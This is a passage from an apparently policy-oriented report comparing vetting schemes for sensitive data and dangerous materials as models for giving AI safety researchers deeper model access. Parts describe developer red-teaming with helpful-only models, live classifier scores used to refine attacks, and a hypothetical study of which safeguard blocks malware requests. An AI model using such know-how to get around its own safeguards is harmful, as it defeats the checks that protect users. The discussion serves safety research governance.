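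If data leaks or someone breaks the terms, the institution and its scientists must tell NIH within 24 hours of identifying the problem and send a detailed report within three business days. Access is tied to a scientist's institution, so a scientist who changes employer must close the project, which includes destroying the data except for limited copies the old institution may keep, and then apply again with the new employer's agreement. This makes changing jobs harder than it would be with a portable credential, but the scientist always has a current employer that has agreed to answer for them.

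NIH still approves each project, a check that delegation doesn't replace.

### The security attestation

In January 2025 NIH raised its security standard. According to the notice as reproduced by the University of Maryland, Baltimore, researchers who get new or renewed access must attest that their institution complies with NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on computers outside the government. The requirement applies whether or not NIH funds the research. NIH set 25 January as the start date, although *NIH GDS Security Standards Update*, from Washington University in St. Louis, gives 2 April.

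Here the scientist vouches for the institution, although few geneticists can judge whether a university's servers meet a long technical standard. The University of Michigan tells scientists, in *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing*, that they must consult IT staff before attesting. Florida State University has scientists certify on a form that they have reviewed NIH's security practices. The form is a reasonable reminder, but if the signing official relies on it alone, the assurance is circular. NIH trusts the official, who trusts the scientist, who trusts that the university's systems are secure.

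NIH also planned to update the web form that signing officials complete, which would at least bring the matter to the attention of someone with authority over the whole institution.

Not all universities were ready in time. COGR, an association of research universities, asked NIH for more time, according to its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). NIH refused, but said that institutions could "deviate" from some of the standard's controls in certain circumstances. An institution may therefore attest to compliance without meeting every control.

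### What auditors found

In *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019), the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, examined how NIH gave foreign scientists access to genetic data. Its auditors picked 20 requests from foreign scientists and found that NIH had followed its policy in approving all of them.

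The auditors then asked about security at the foreign institutions. NIH treated security training as essential but did not verify that foreign scientists had completed it. It also strongly recommended that foreign institutions have a security plan, but did not verify that they had one.

NIH's reply states the case for delegation well. It argued that institutions take on responsibility by signing, under the same process it uses for grant applications and contracts. It said that supervising different types of scientist directly would be "inefficient and burdensome" and difficult to enforce. NIH agreed to make training and security plans compulsory, but not to add controls to confirm that scientists and institutions had complied.

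The 2019 audit covered only foreign scientists and found no leak. In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at researchers more generally. It found that NIH still did not proactively audit whether users encrypted the data or restricted physical access to their servers. NIH looked at an institution's security once it had reason to suspect a problem. NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be hard because of the amount of research involved. In fiscal year 2023 alone, NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data.

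Between July 2018 and May 2024, NIH confirmed 40 violations. Ten were failures to cite the NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not count as a security matter. Seven involved research outside the approved request, seven were security breaches such as compromised servers, and three involved unapproved people using the data. The rest varied, and two of them resulted from NIH's own errors. NIH learned of violations from its reviews of renewals and final reports, from researchers who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers.

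Forty violations in almost six years is very few for a system of that size, which may mean that most institutions keep their promises. But the figure can't show how often institutions break the rules, because all three ways of finding violations depend on someone at the institution writing something down or speaking up. GAO warned that NIH might be missing violations that researchers don't report.

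NIH has also refused institutions because of where they are. The 2019 auditors criticised it for giving access to Chinese companies that the FBI had linked to the Chinese government. NIH objected that the auditors relied on a single piece of testimony about a theoretical risk. But in April 2024 it told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Until then, it had approved requests from these countries at about the same rate as others, around 78%, and none of the 40 violations involved them. NIH's reasons included the work of reviewing such requests and doubts about whether a small number of applicants were who they claimed to be. Honest laboratories in these countries also lost the chance of access because NIH could not easily tell them from dishonest ones.

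One NIH programme, All of Us, does much more of its own monitoring. It collects health and genetic data from volunteers, and researchers must analyse the data on its cloud platform. GAO reported that the programme randomly audits compliance and that the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. But a later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* of All of Us, found weaknesses. NIH pays an outside organisation to run the programme's data centre, so it had delegated the platform itself. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reported that staff who logged in from abroad saw only a pop-up warning and could carry on, and that researchers could download sensitive data against the rules. According to the Office of Inspector General, NIH agreed with all five recommendations, and the office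 had closed several of them as implemented by April 2026.

NIH (2025) cited GAO's criticism in December when it proposed a new policy for sensitive data. The proposal would let repositories outside NIH's own system qualify if they review requests in advance, confirm identities, restrict sharing with the six countries and apply a recognised security standard. These minimum conditions do not include inspecting the institutions that receive the data.

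### Agreements between developers and evaluators

AI safety evaluators also get access through their institutions, but by negotiation. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* names three that have tested its models: METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the relationship with the government institutes developed. It began with consultations. Over time the institutes received access at various stages of a model's development, and under separate agreements each tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic gave them much more than a Red Team member of its cybersecurity programme gets:

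- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, including helpful-only ones
- prototypes of safeguards before release
- internal documents on how the safeguards work, weaknesses already found, and the detailed rules on prohibited requests
- the classifiers' scores as they came in, so that testers could see how an attack was doing and adjust it

The range of models lets testers develop an attack on a model with no safeguards, then refine it against models with stronger and stronger safeguards. During critical phases the teams spoke every day.

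Access goes to the institute. Anthropic values "trusted government red-teamers" for their expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, but it does not name any of them or explain how the institutes select or check their staff. There is no form, list of required evidence or published standard like those in the cybersecurity programme. An established evaluator may not need one, since both sides can build trust by working together, but a new evaluator cannot know what it would have to show.

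These agreements are voluntary, so a leak could end the next round of testing. That gives evaluators a reason to protect what they learn, but it might also make them reluctant to embarrass the company. The published account of the terms comes from Anthropic, so it probably shows the arrangement at its best.

Embedded assessments, such as METR's three weeks at Anthropic, rely more on trust in the individual. METR took responsibility for the work, but Anthropic could also judge METR's one tester directly because they were at hand every day. Few developers could judge hundreds of researchers this way.

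### What an institution adds, and what it can hide

An institution can do several things that a scheme for individuals can't. It can take back a laptop and close an account on the day someone resigns. A manager may notice that a colleague is in trouble long before it shows up in a criminal record. If a breach leads to a claim, an institution usually has more money than its staff to meet it, and sometimes has insurance. Institutions also have more to lose. For example, NIH can suspend an institution's access to all its controlled genetic data, which would stop the work of scientists who had nothing to do with the violation.

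The strength of that threat depends on how likely discovery is. Nobody at the institution gains much from checking carefully before signing, because refusing stops a colleague's project and signing without checking usually has no consequences. NIH refused to verify security plans, which left this incentive unchanged.

An institution may also protect its own people. Reporting a breach is embarrassing, and the person who decides whether to report it may have approved the researcher. According to GAO, NIH often did not penalise researchers who found their own violation and fixed it quickly. This leniency makes it easier to report a breach, but it does not increase the penalty for staying silent.

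Universities also have visiting fellows, honorary appointees and affiliates who may rarely come to the building. If one of them uses the university's access from home, the developer has the university's signature but little more assurance than if it had approved the person directly. Anthropic's rule that only the named team may join is a sensible response, though the organisation decides who counts as a member. NIH requires the scientist to be a permanent employee, which is stricter and easier to check.

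AI developers that host their models have an advantage over NIH. Most of NIH's users have downloaded the data, after which NIH sees very little. A developer that hosts its model can see when a researcher asks for something far outside the agreed work, without waiting for the institution to report it. But it depends on the institution to control what happens after the researcher receives the answer, such as who else reads the transcript and where it ends up. Anthropic relies on attestation for those controls.

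The developer could inspect some institutions. GAO describes a study of autism and child development run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC officials visit the research sites at least once every two years and review their data security. The study had received only 11 requests for genetic data since 2018. NIH could not make such visits for tens of thousands of requests, but a developer giving a few dozen institutions models with reduced refusals could visit them all.

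### The three applicants

Suppose the developer now accepts applications only from institutions. The postdoc's university has lawyers and would easily pass business verification. The middle steps of delegation are the problem, because the administrator who signs may never have met the postdoc, and the university may not control the postdoc's computer. Under a rule like NIH's, the postdoc couldn't apply. A professor would hold the access and supervise the work, which might improve the study's security but would leave the postdoc dependent on the professor's interest in it. A postdoc who moved to a lab at another university halfway through would have to stop until the new university agreed.

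The employee of the evaluation organisation benefits from this route, because the developer takes into account the secure machines and staff rules that the individual route ignored, and the organisation can end the access of anyone who leaves. A new organisation may have trouble proving itself. A firm on Anthropic's small-firm route must have existed for a year and have two certified testers and recent work to show. An AI evaluator might similarly need two published evaluations and a reference from another developer, but a first-time applicant could not get the reference without already having had access somewhere.

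Relying on institutions shuts out independent researchers. NIH will not consider a request from someone without a home institution, and Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access. A researcher could register a company, and Anthropic's rules for testing firms do not set a minimum number of staff. If the company were credited with finding a recently catalogued flaw, that would count as evidence but would not guarantee approval. But the company's administrator, background checker, security officer and only user would all be the same person, so the developer would have an institution's attestation without anyone inside the institution to supervise the researcher.

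## Approving a project with a defined scope

A developer can learn little about security or supervision from a one-person company, but can still examine the work the researcher proposes. The European Union approves access to the internal data of large online platforms one project at a time, and NIH does the same for human genetic data. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of this approach for the security practitioners in their cybersecurity programmes.

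### What a project application contains

An application needs enough detail for a reviewer to disagree with it. It states the research question, the method, the depth of access and the reason for it, the people involved, what they will publish or share, and when the work ends. The reason for the depth of access is the most useful part because it lets a reviewer approve the study with less access than the applicant requested. If ordinary use of the model would answer the question, the developer can leave all its safeguards on.

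The developer can turn most of these entries into settings. Suppose the postdoc from the earlier example wants to find out whether the model's training or a separate classifier blocks requests for malware. The application and the resulting limits might look like this:

| Part of the application | The postdoc's entry | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which safeguard blocks requests for malware? | Reduced refusals for cybersecurity only |
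| Method | Send 3,000 test requests with the classifier on, then again with it off | A cap of 6,000 requests, plus a margin for mistakes |
| Depth of access | Ordinary use doesn't show which safeguard acted | A switch for the classifier; no fine-tuning and no view of activations |
| People | The postdoc and one doctoral student | Two logins |
| Outputs | A paper with success rates but no working malware | Nothing in software; a promise in the agreement |
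| End date | Six months after approval | Access keys that expire on that day |

Software can end a project's access on the agreed date. It is less reliable for checking whether each request still serves the approved research question, so someone has to read the logs. Any promise about outputs depends on the researcher keeping it.

### The EU's vetted researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires those services to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. Researchers apply to the company itself for data that anyone can see on the service (Article 40(12)), and to a public regulator for internal data, such as what individual users saw or how the company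 tested a new feature (Article 40(4)). The rules for internal data came fully into effect only in October 2025 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, each applicant for internal data must:

- have an affiliation with a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
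- disclose who funds the research
- be able to meet the security and confidentiality requirements for the data
- show that the data and the time frame are necessary for the research and proportionate to it
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them
- commit to publishing the results free of charge

An applicant who meets these conditions becomes a "vetted researcher", but only for one project. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, people apply for the status "for a specific research project". A regulator can judge whether data is necessary only for a particular study, so someone who starts a different study has to show necessity again.

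Under the EU's affiliation rule, everyone named in an application must show a legal tie to a research organisation, such as an employment contract. EU copyright law defines research organisations broadly as universities, research institutes and similar bodies that operate not for profit or in the public interest. Unlike NIH, the EU does not require applicants to be senior.

The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, decides whether to approve a project. In 2025 the Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025). Researchers may apply to the deciding regulator directly or through the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the file on. The deciding regulator then has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, either to send the company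 a "reasoned request" for the data or to tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.

A company that receives a request may ask the regulator to amend it if the company doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would create a serious weakness in security or confidentiality. Commercial objections can change how the company gives access, but they don't automatically entitle it to refuse. If the regulator rejects the company's arguments, the company may ask for mediation and must pay for it. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

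The request also limits access to the approved scope, setting the start and end dates and the conditions in between. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a protected computer system in which researchers analyse data without receiving a copy. Its operator must give each researcher a unique login that opens only the data in the request, and must keep logs for auditors. The company may not restrict the researchers' analysis tools. Under Article 40 a public body writes the scope, whereas in an AI developer's own programme the company under study would both write and enforce it.

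The procedure has been slow to produce any access. A researcher who applied in October 2025 could have expected a decision by about the end of February 2026. In May the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) described a meeting with the platforms to prepare for the first requests. In June *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, from the Irish law firm Matheson, reported that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any, and mentioned a report that it had rejected one application. In September Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had approved no applications for internal data, according to the media researcher Axel Bruns's notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). She also said that regulators put applicants through several rounds of questions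 before considering approval, and that researchers need a separate application for each platform. Bruns's notes are not an official count, but they agree with Matheson's account. Some of the delay may arise because the procedure is new and each early decision raises questions that nobody has settled.

The same rules will soon apply to OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). The new duties, including data access, will cover ChatGPT's search function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A vetted researcher might then ask for records of how that function handles questions about an election. But Article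 40 gives access to data, so it would not get the postdoc a model with reduced refusals.

### NIH's data access committees

NIH routinely reviews projects, and each approval is for "a particular project", in the words of a 2019 NIH filing. After a signing official has approved a request, it goes to a data access committee at NIH, according to NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*. Each dataset is assigned to one committee. Some committees belong to a single NIH institute, while others serve several with similar interests, such as the one that covers addiction, ageing and mental health.

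The committee may approve the request, reject it or send it back for revision. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* lists three reasons for asking an applicant for more information: the research conflicts with the limits on using the data, its intent is unclear, or it could harm a group of people, for example by stigmatising them. The committee can therefore check the proposal against written limits. An AI developer's usage policies describe what ordinary customers may not do, so they are of little help in deciding whether a safeguards study justifies access to a helpful-only model.

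NIH received about 47,200 requests for data in fiscal year 2023, or nearly 190 per working day, although one project can generate several because it may need datasets that belong to different committees. The committees approved around 78% of requests, but that rate doesn't measure how many harmful projects they stopped, since they may also turn down an honest study that doesn't fit the limits on the data. By comparison, France's committee on statistical confidentiality examines almost 750 requests a year for access to government records, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

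Checks that others make first also let NIH's committees concentrate on the research. At the University of California San Diego, the office that signs for the university won't approve a request until the researcher's computer system meets NIH's security standard, according to UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*.

An NIH project can also keep its permission when its lead scientist changes. If the signing official agrees to a transfer, a new lead scientist takes over the project and the old one loses access to it, according to NIH guidance that was online in 2019. A portable credential would have followed the old lead instead.

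### Project limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's terms for organisations in its cybersecurity programme refer to "Approved Use Cases". An organisation describes on a form how it will use the programme. It must tell OpenAI about any material change to those answers and immediately report any suspected use for an unapproved purpose. This resembles project approval, but the terms define approved use cases as "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", which could describe almost everything a security team does. A team could switch to entirely different work and still meet the definition, although it would have to update its form.

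The version for governments has a narrower scope. Contractors may use it only to support the approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure, not for their own company's general security or to develop commercial products.

OpenAI also restricts where the extra access works. An approval names an organisation, a workspace and an API project, and the organisation then turns on Daybreak for that project. An API project is a section of a customer's account with its own keys, and it could hold one study or many. For newer models, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, each request must specify the Daybreak tier, or the standard safeguards apply. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red, so OpenAI can also limit a customer to particular models.

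Anthropic does much the same with workspaces. Its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a programme applies only to requests from the workspaces an administrator chooses, and only if they meet its requirements. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people and Specialized Access up to 25. An organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. These settings keep reduced refusals away from an organisation's other staff and its customers, but they do not show whether a request from a chosen workspace belongs to the work the organisation described.

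Anthropic comes closer to project review when it approves each client service separately, based on a description of how the service runs. It aims to decide in about a week, and applicants can't edit or withdraw an application after submitting it. Organisations that want Specialized Access must also list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access, just as a research application has to justify deeper access. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government and sets no target time for a decision.

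Both companies have also offered researchers free API credits based on a written proposal. Credits pay for requests but don't by themselves change how the model answers, so a researcher who studies safeguards will still get the same refusals. These proposals are also much easier to decide on, because a mistake mainly wastes some computing time.

### What a written scope makes possible

A written scope is most useful after approval. A developer that has vetted someone for security work in general has to decide whether each odd request is misuse, but with a plan on file it only has to decide whether the request belongs to the study. If the postdoc's project concerns malware and the account is used to ask about nerve agents, the developer can pause the account without having to prove bad intent. For the same reason, NIH can treat research outside an approved request as a violation.

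The plan also protects honest researchers. Six thousand malware requests in a week would alarm any monitoring team, but a reviewer who can see that the postdoc proposed them has no reason to cut off access mid-experiment.

A narrow grant also makes it less risky for a developer to give access to someone it doesn't know. The postdoc may have no record of handling dangerous material, but a limit of 6,000 requests on one subject and two logins restricts what they could do. Such limits protect less as access deepens. A helpful-only model might give away something dangerous in a single answer, so a cap on requests does little to prevent harm. A defined scope hardly limits what someone can do with model weights, because the developer can't enforce an end date on a copy.

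### Changes of plan and time limits

Safety researchers often learn what they should have asked only after they see results. An afternoon's testing in the first week might show the postdoc that the classifier does nearly all the blocking and misses requests in some languages. Why this happens is a new question, and answering it might require access to the classifier's scores. Under the EU's time limit, the postdoc could wait 16 weeks for permission to investigate.

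An amendment procedure can shorten the wait if researchers can use it to request changes. In the EU's delegated regulation, amendment requests come from companies that object to handing over data. For AI research, a developer could let researchers change their question without approval if they keep the same subject and depth of access, and require a quick review when they want more access, more people or a new kind of dangerous output. The French committee is studying broader authorisations combined with continuous checks on how researchers use the data, and some data schemes have dropped project review entirely. But a wider scope makes misuse harder to spot, and one that covers any direction a study might take would be little better than OpenAI's definition of approved use cases.

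Review time matters less if low tiers don't require project review. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait. A postdoc could use that time to test the method on less dangerous requests, and the results would improve the application.

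### Who reviews, and what they learn

A reviewer must understand the work well enough to question it. The Irish regulator has to judge whether a project contributes to understanding systemic risks, which Matheson counts among the regulator's "inherently complex evaluations". Deciding whether a study of safeguards needs a helpful-only model is probably at least as hard. The EU lets regulators consult outside experts, who must have proven expertise and no conflict of interest, such as ties to the applicants or the company. AI developers could do the same, but AI safety is a small field, and many of the people who know it best have worked for a developer, taken money from one or hope to.

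The developer's own staff have the expertise to vet projects, but they also have an interest in the result. The social media platform X shows what can happen when the company under study decides. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act leaves platforms to decide who gets public data, and the European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). X had refused researchers who could not prove beyond doubt that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. The German news site netzpolitik.org, in *Digital Services Act*, compares this to making researchers prove that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over data access, and accepted its promises of reform in July 2026. Samuel (2026)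 notes in *X's Data Access Remedies* that nobody yet knows what the reformed vetting will look like.

An AI developer might be more generous than X, particularly if it wants to find its own weaknesses. But it would still more readily approve a study of a fault it has already fixed than one that could delay its next model. An outside board like the one Bucknall and Trager proposed would reduce that conflict of interest, but independence doesn't guarantee access. By September 2026 the regulators, who had no product to protect, had approved none of the applications for internal data, while X had accepted a few for public data.

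Researchers who study online platforms can also go to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, public data for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. The organisation had lost an earlier case over German elections because the judges thought it had waited too long to sue. A researcher has no comparable right to enforce when an AI developer denies them access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

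Project review also gives the developer advance notice of the plan. The developer could then fix the weakness that the researcher intends to study, which would be good for users but would leave the study describing a model that no longer exists. Under the EU procedure, the regulator can keep the full method to itself. Its request to the company has to include only a summary of the topic and the data, the conditions of access, and the researchers' names if the company needs them to give the researchers access. Withholding the method would help less with a hosted AI model, because the developer receives every query and could work out the method from the first few hundred. The developer could instead promise to keep one version of the model unchanged until the study ends, and keep the plan away from the team that maintains the safeguards.

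The hardest problem is that a good proposal can hide a bad purpose. A plausible research plan is easy to write, especially with a chatbot's help. Someone who wants to sell methods of getting past a model's safeguards could submit the postdoc's application almost word for word, send the same requests and finish on time. Monitoring would find nothing outside the scope, because the misuse would happen later, when the applicant sold the methods. Reviewers could ask for earlier papers or a reference, but they would then be vetting the person as well as the project.

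### The three applicants

Suppose the developer judges only the proposed work. The postdoc does well, with a clear question and an explanation of why the method needs more than ordinary use of the model. Under rules like the EU's, an employment contract would be enough to show affiliation, and no professor would need to hold the access. Problems could arise later if the results raise a new question or the postdoc changes jobs. If the developer copied NIH's rules on transfers, the university could continue the project under a new leader, and the postdoc who designed the study would lose access.

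Project approval works badly for the employee of the evaluation organisation if every evaluation needs a new application. METR's embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI lasted three weeks at most, so a 16-week review would have taken far longer than the work. An evaluator that must test a model before release can't wait that long. The developer could instead approve a type of evaluation once, much as Anthropic approves a client service, and let the organisation run several evaluations of that type. The EU's condition on commercial interests would also be an obstacle for an organisation that developers pay for testing.

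When a researcher is independent, the developer can judge the project instead of an employer. In the EU, someone without an affiliation can't apply for internal data, but the Commission has rejected attempts to make access to public data depend on an institutional affiliation, according to the netzpolitik.org article. Based on the plan, a developer could approve a small study with low limits, and it could host the work in a secure environment, which would make the researcher's own laptop less of a risk. The researcher would still see the model's answers and could remember or photograph a dangerous one. The developer would also be relying on a plan from someone it had not checked, with no employer to ask whether that person had done similar work.

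## Requiring more than one kind of approval

A developer that requires more than one kind of approval can avoid relying on a plan from someone it hasn't checked. Some older regimes do this. British scientists who experiment on animals need approval for themselves, their project and their workplace. American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens need approval for the laboratory and for everyone with access to the samples. Extra approvals take time and turn away some honest people. How much protection they add depends largely on whether the different approvals fail in the same cases.

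### Three licences for animal research

The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covers any procedure on an animal that may cause at least as much pain or distress as a properly given injection. Anyone carrying out such a procedure needs a personal licence for that kind of procedure and animal. The procedure must also belong to a programme of work in a project licence and happen at a place which that licence names. A skilled scientist in an excellent laboratory therefore still breaks the law by doing a regulated experiment that no project licence covers.

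The workplace normally needs a licence too. The Home Office, the government department that issues the licences in England, Scotland and Wales, describes its checks in the Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (2024):

| | Personal licence | Project licence | Establishment licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The person who carries out the procedures | One named person who manages the work | An individual, or an organisation such as a university |
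| Main checks | Age, education, training, and an endorsement from the workplace's training officer | Whether the likely benefits justify the harm to the animals, and whether the work could use fewer animals or none | Premises, equipment and staff, including a visit by an inspector |
| Duration | Until revoked, with a review at least every five years | Up to five years | Until revoked |
| Target for a decision | 20 working days | 40 working days, or 55 for complex work | 40 working days |

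The University of Cambridge lists a newer edition of the guidance, dated 10 July 2026, so some details may have changed.

Each licence covers something the others leave out. New personal licence holders work under supervision until they have demonstrated their competence, because a good research plan doesn't prove that its author can anaesthetise a rat. A competent person may still propose a pointless experiment, so inspectors weigh the harm of each programme against its benefit. The animals also need care at the weekend, whoever is running the study, and the establishment licence names the people responsible for animal welfare, veterinary advice, training, information and compliance.

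Applicants don't need three new approvals for every experiment, which would be a heavy burden, because the licences last for different lengths of time and many experiments share them. The Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024* lists 134 licensed establishments, 13,311 active personal licences and 2,315 active project licences at the end of that year, an average of about 99 licensed people and 17 projects per establishment. During the year the regulator granted 2,164 personal licences and 472 project licences but only two establishment licences, and it had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time inspectors in its licensing team. A licensed scientist who joins an existing project at a licensed university needs no new licence if the existing ones cover the work.

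The personal licence has also become more portable. The original Act required it to name the holder's place of work, but *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* removed that requirement. A licence holder can now usually work at any licensed establishment in the country, after contacting its training officer and getting the project licence holder's permission. If AI developers had a similar rule, the postdoc from the earlier example could change universities without repeating the personal check, although the study would still need permission to continue in the new lab.

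The Home Office tries to stop one person from supplying all the approvals. For any group of animals, at least three different people must share five roles: the holders of the three licences, the welfare officer and the vet. A training officer who wants a personal licence must get another training officer to endorse the application. The researcher who registers a one-person company to apply for AI access would fail under these rules.

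This separation is only partial. The establishment's training officer endorses personal applications, its ethical review body examines project applications, and its licence holder or a delegate countersigns them. A careless university could therefore weaken two of the three checks at once. The Home Office limits this risk by judging each project itself and visiting a workplace before licensing it.

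### People, projects, settings, data and outputs

Managers of sensitive data often group their controls under the Five Safes, which are safe people, safe projects, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. The UK's scheme for research on government records has a control for each. Public bodies may share data under the Digital Economy Act 2017 if the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the people involved and the research. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act*, an accredited processor (an organisation that prepares or hosts the data) first removes identifying details. An accredited researcher then works on the data in a secure environment, and the processor checks what the researcher takes out or publishes for anything that might identify someone.

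The last column below suggests how an AI developer might apply the same headings to the postdoc's study of safeguards.

| Heading | UK government data | Research access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| People | An accredited researcher with training in handling data | A vetted postdoc with training in handling dangerous answers |
| Projects | A panel accredits each project | A reviewer approves the study |
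| Settings | A secure environment | A locked-down computer system that the developer hosts |
| Data | Records without identifying details | Reduced refusals for malware only |
| Outputs | The processor checks results before they leave | Someone checks the draft paper for working malware |

Only the controls on people and projects depend on predicting how someone will behave, so the other three still work if the prediction was wrong. A researcher who lied to get accredited still receives records without names and still has to get the results past an output check. The protection is weaker for AI. Removing names makes a record less harmful no matter who reads it, but the postdoc may need to see the dangerous answer itself.

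The UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* describes a review of each project by three members of its accreditation panel, at least one of them independent. A researcher's own accreditation carries over from one project to the next. In 2026 the Authority proposed new criteria, set out in its *Digital Economy Act 2017*, under which researchers would renew their accreditation every five years. They would need a degree with training in research methods, or two years of applied research experience, and would have to complete a course and sign a declaration. The criteria don't require an employer. Someone still gaining the skills could get provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher agreed to supervise and take responsibility for their work.

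The proposal keeps the three statuses separate. The Authority could withdraw a researcher's accreditation without cancelling the project, and a replacement could join. But the research could continue only while everyone required to be accredited still was. Processors would have to agree to audits, so the Authority would not have to rely on their attestations the way NIH relies on those of universities.

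### All of Us approves the person and the institution

All of Us, NIH's store of volunteers' health data, requires approval of the researcher and their institution, but not of each project. Its *Data Access Framework* describes access as "user based, rather than project based". The institution signs an agreement with the programme. According to the programme's *Access and DURA Support Questions*, the researcher must also set up an account with two-factor authentication, verify their identity through an online service, complete training and sign a code of conduct that forbids identifying participants. The programme then issues a "data passport", which the researcher needs for both of its restricted tiers. The more sensitive tier requires additional approval.

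A passport holder can start a new study without waiting for the committee approval that NIH's ordinary controlled-access system requires. In exchange, All of Us requires users to describe each project and publishes the descriptions in searchable form so that others can audit them. A volunteer who objects to a study can find out that it exists. But researchers write the descriptions themselves, so someone with a bad purpose could describe a harmless one. Publishing a description also does not stop a study that has already begun.

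All of Us can skip project review partly because it makes every project less dangerous by removing obvious identifiers before researchers see the data and monitoring their work on its own platform. An AI developer could do something similar at a low tier, where no study gets much access. This would suit the evaluation organisation in the earlier example, whose staff could start a new test the same day and publish a short description, or file a confidential one if the model was unreleased. Skipping review would be riskier with a helpful-only model, because someone could cause harm before anyone read the description.

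All of Us restricts its research platform to people whose institutions have signed the agreement. Both approvals are compulsory, so a person with excellent references but no institution gets access to neither tier. The programme's stated aims are broader. Its framework includes citizen scientists and people outside academic medical centres, and an All of Us policy document allows any individual to become an authorised user by following the appropriate process.

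### Registered laboratories and cleared staff

The United States calls the pathogens and toxins it controls most tightly "select agents". A laboratory must register with the government to hold them. It may not give anyone access to them until the government has approved that person too, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The laboratory's responsible official starts the application, and the FBI runs a "security risk assessment". An archived version of the program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes this as an electronic records check against a list of legal prohibitions. According to the program's current page, the assessment also covers responsible officials and non-governmental organisations themselves.

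The rule treats anyone who could gain possession of an agent as having access, so maintenance staff may need approval. An AI developer that copied this rule would have to vet both the researcher who wrote the prompts and any colleague who can open the folder of transcripts.

The man the US government blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks was an insider. That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores reached news organisations and the offices of US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI formally concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before any trial, and had maintained his innocence (Thomas, Cloherty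 and Ryan, *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, 2011).

The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had claimed. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask in Ivins's laboratory, but concluded that science alone could not establish where the letter spores came from. The Council reviewed only the biological, physical and chemical evidence, not the rest of the FBI's case, so its report neither confirms nor overturns the conclusion about Ivins.

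The FBI's records checks began only after the letters, with existing laboratories joining the system during 2003, so the case can't show whether they work. But if the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, a check on the workplace might have helped little. He worked for the Army, at a laboratory with good reasons to keep anthrax, and his job gave him a good reason to handle it, so approving the institution and the research would have approved him as well.

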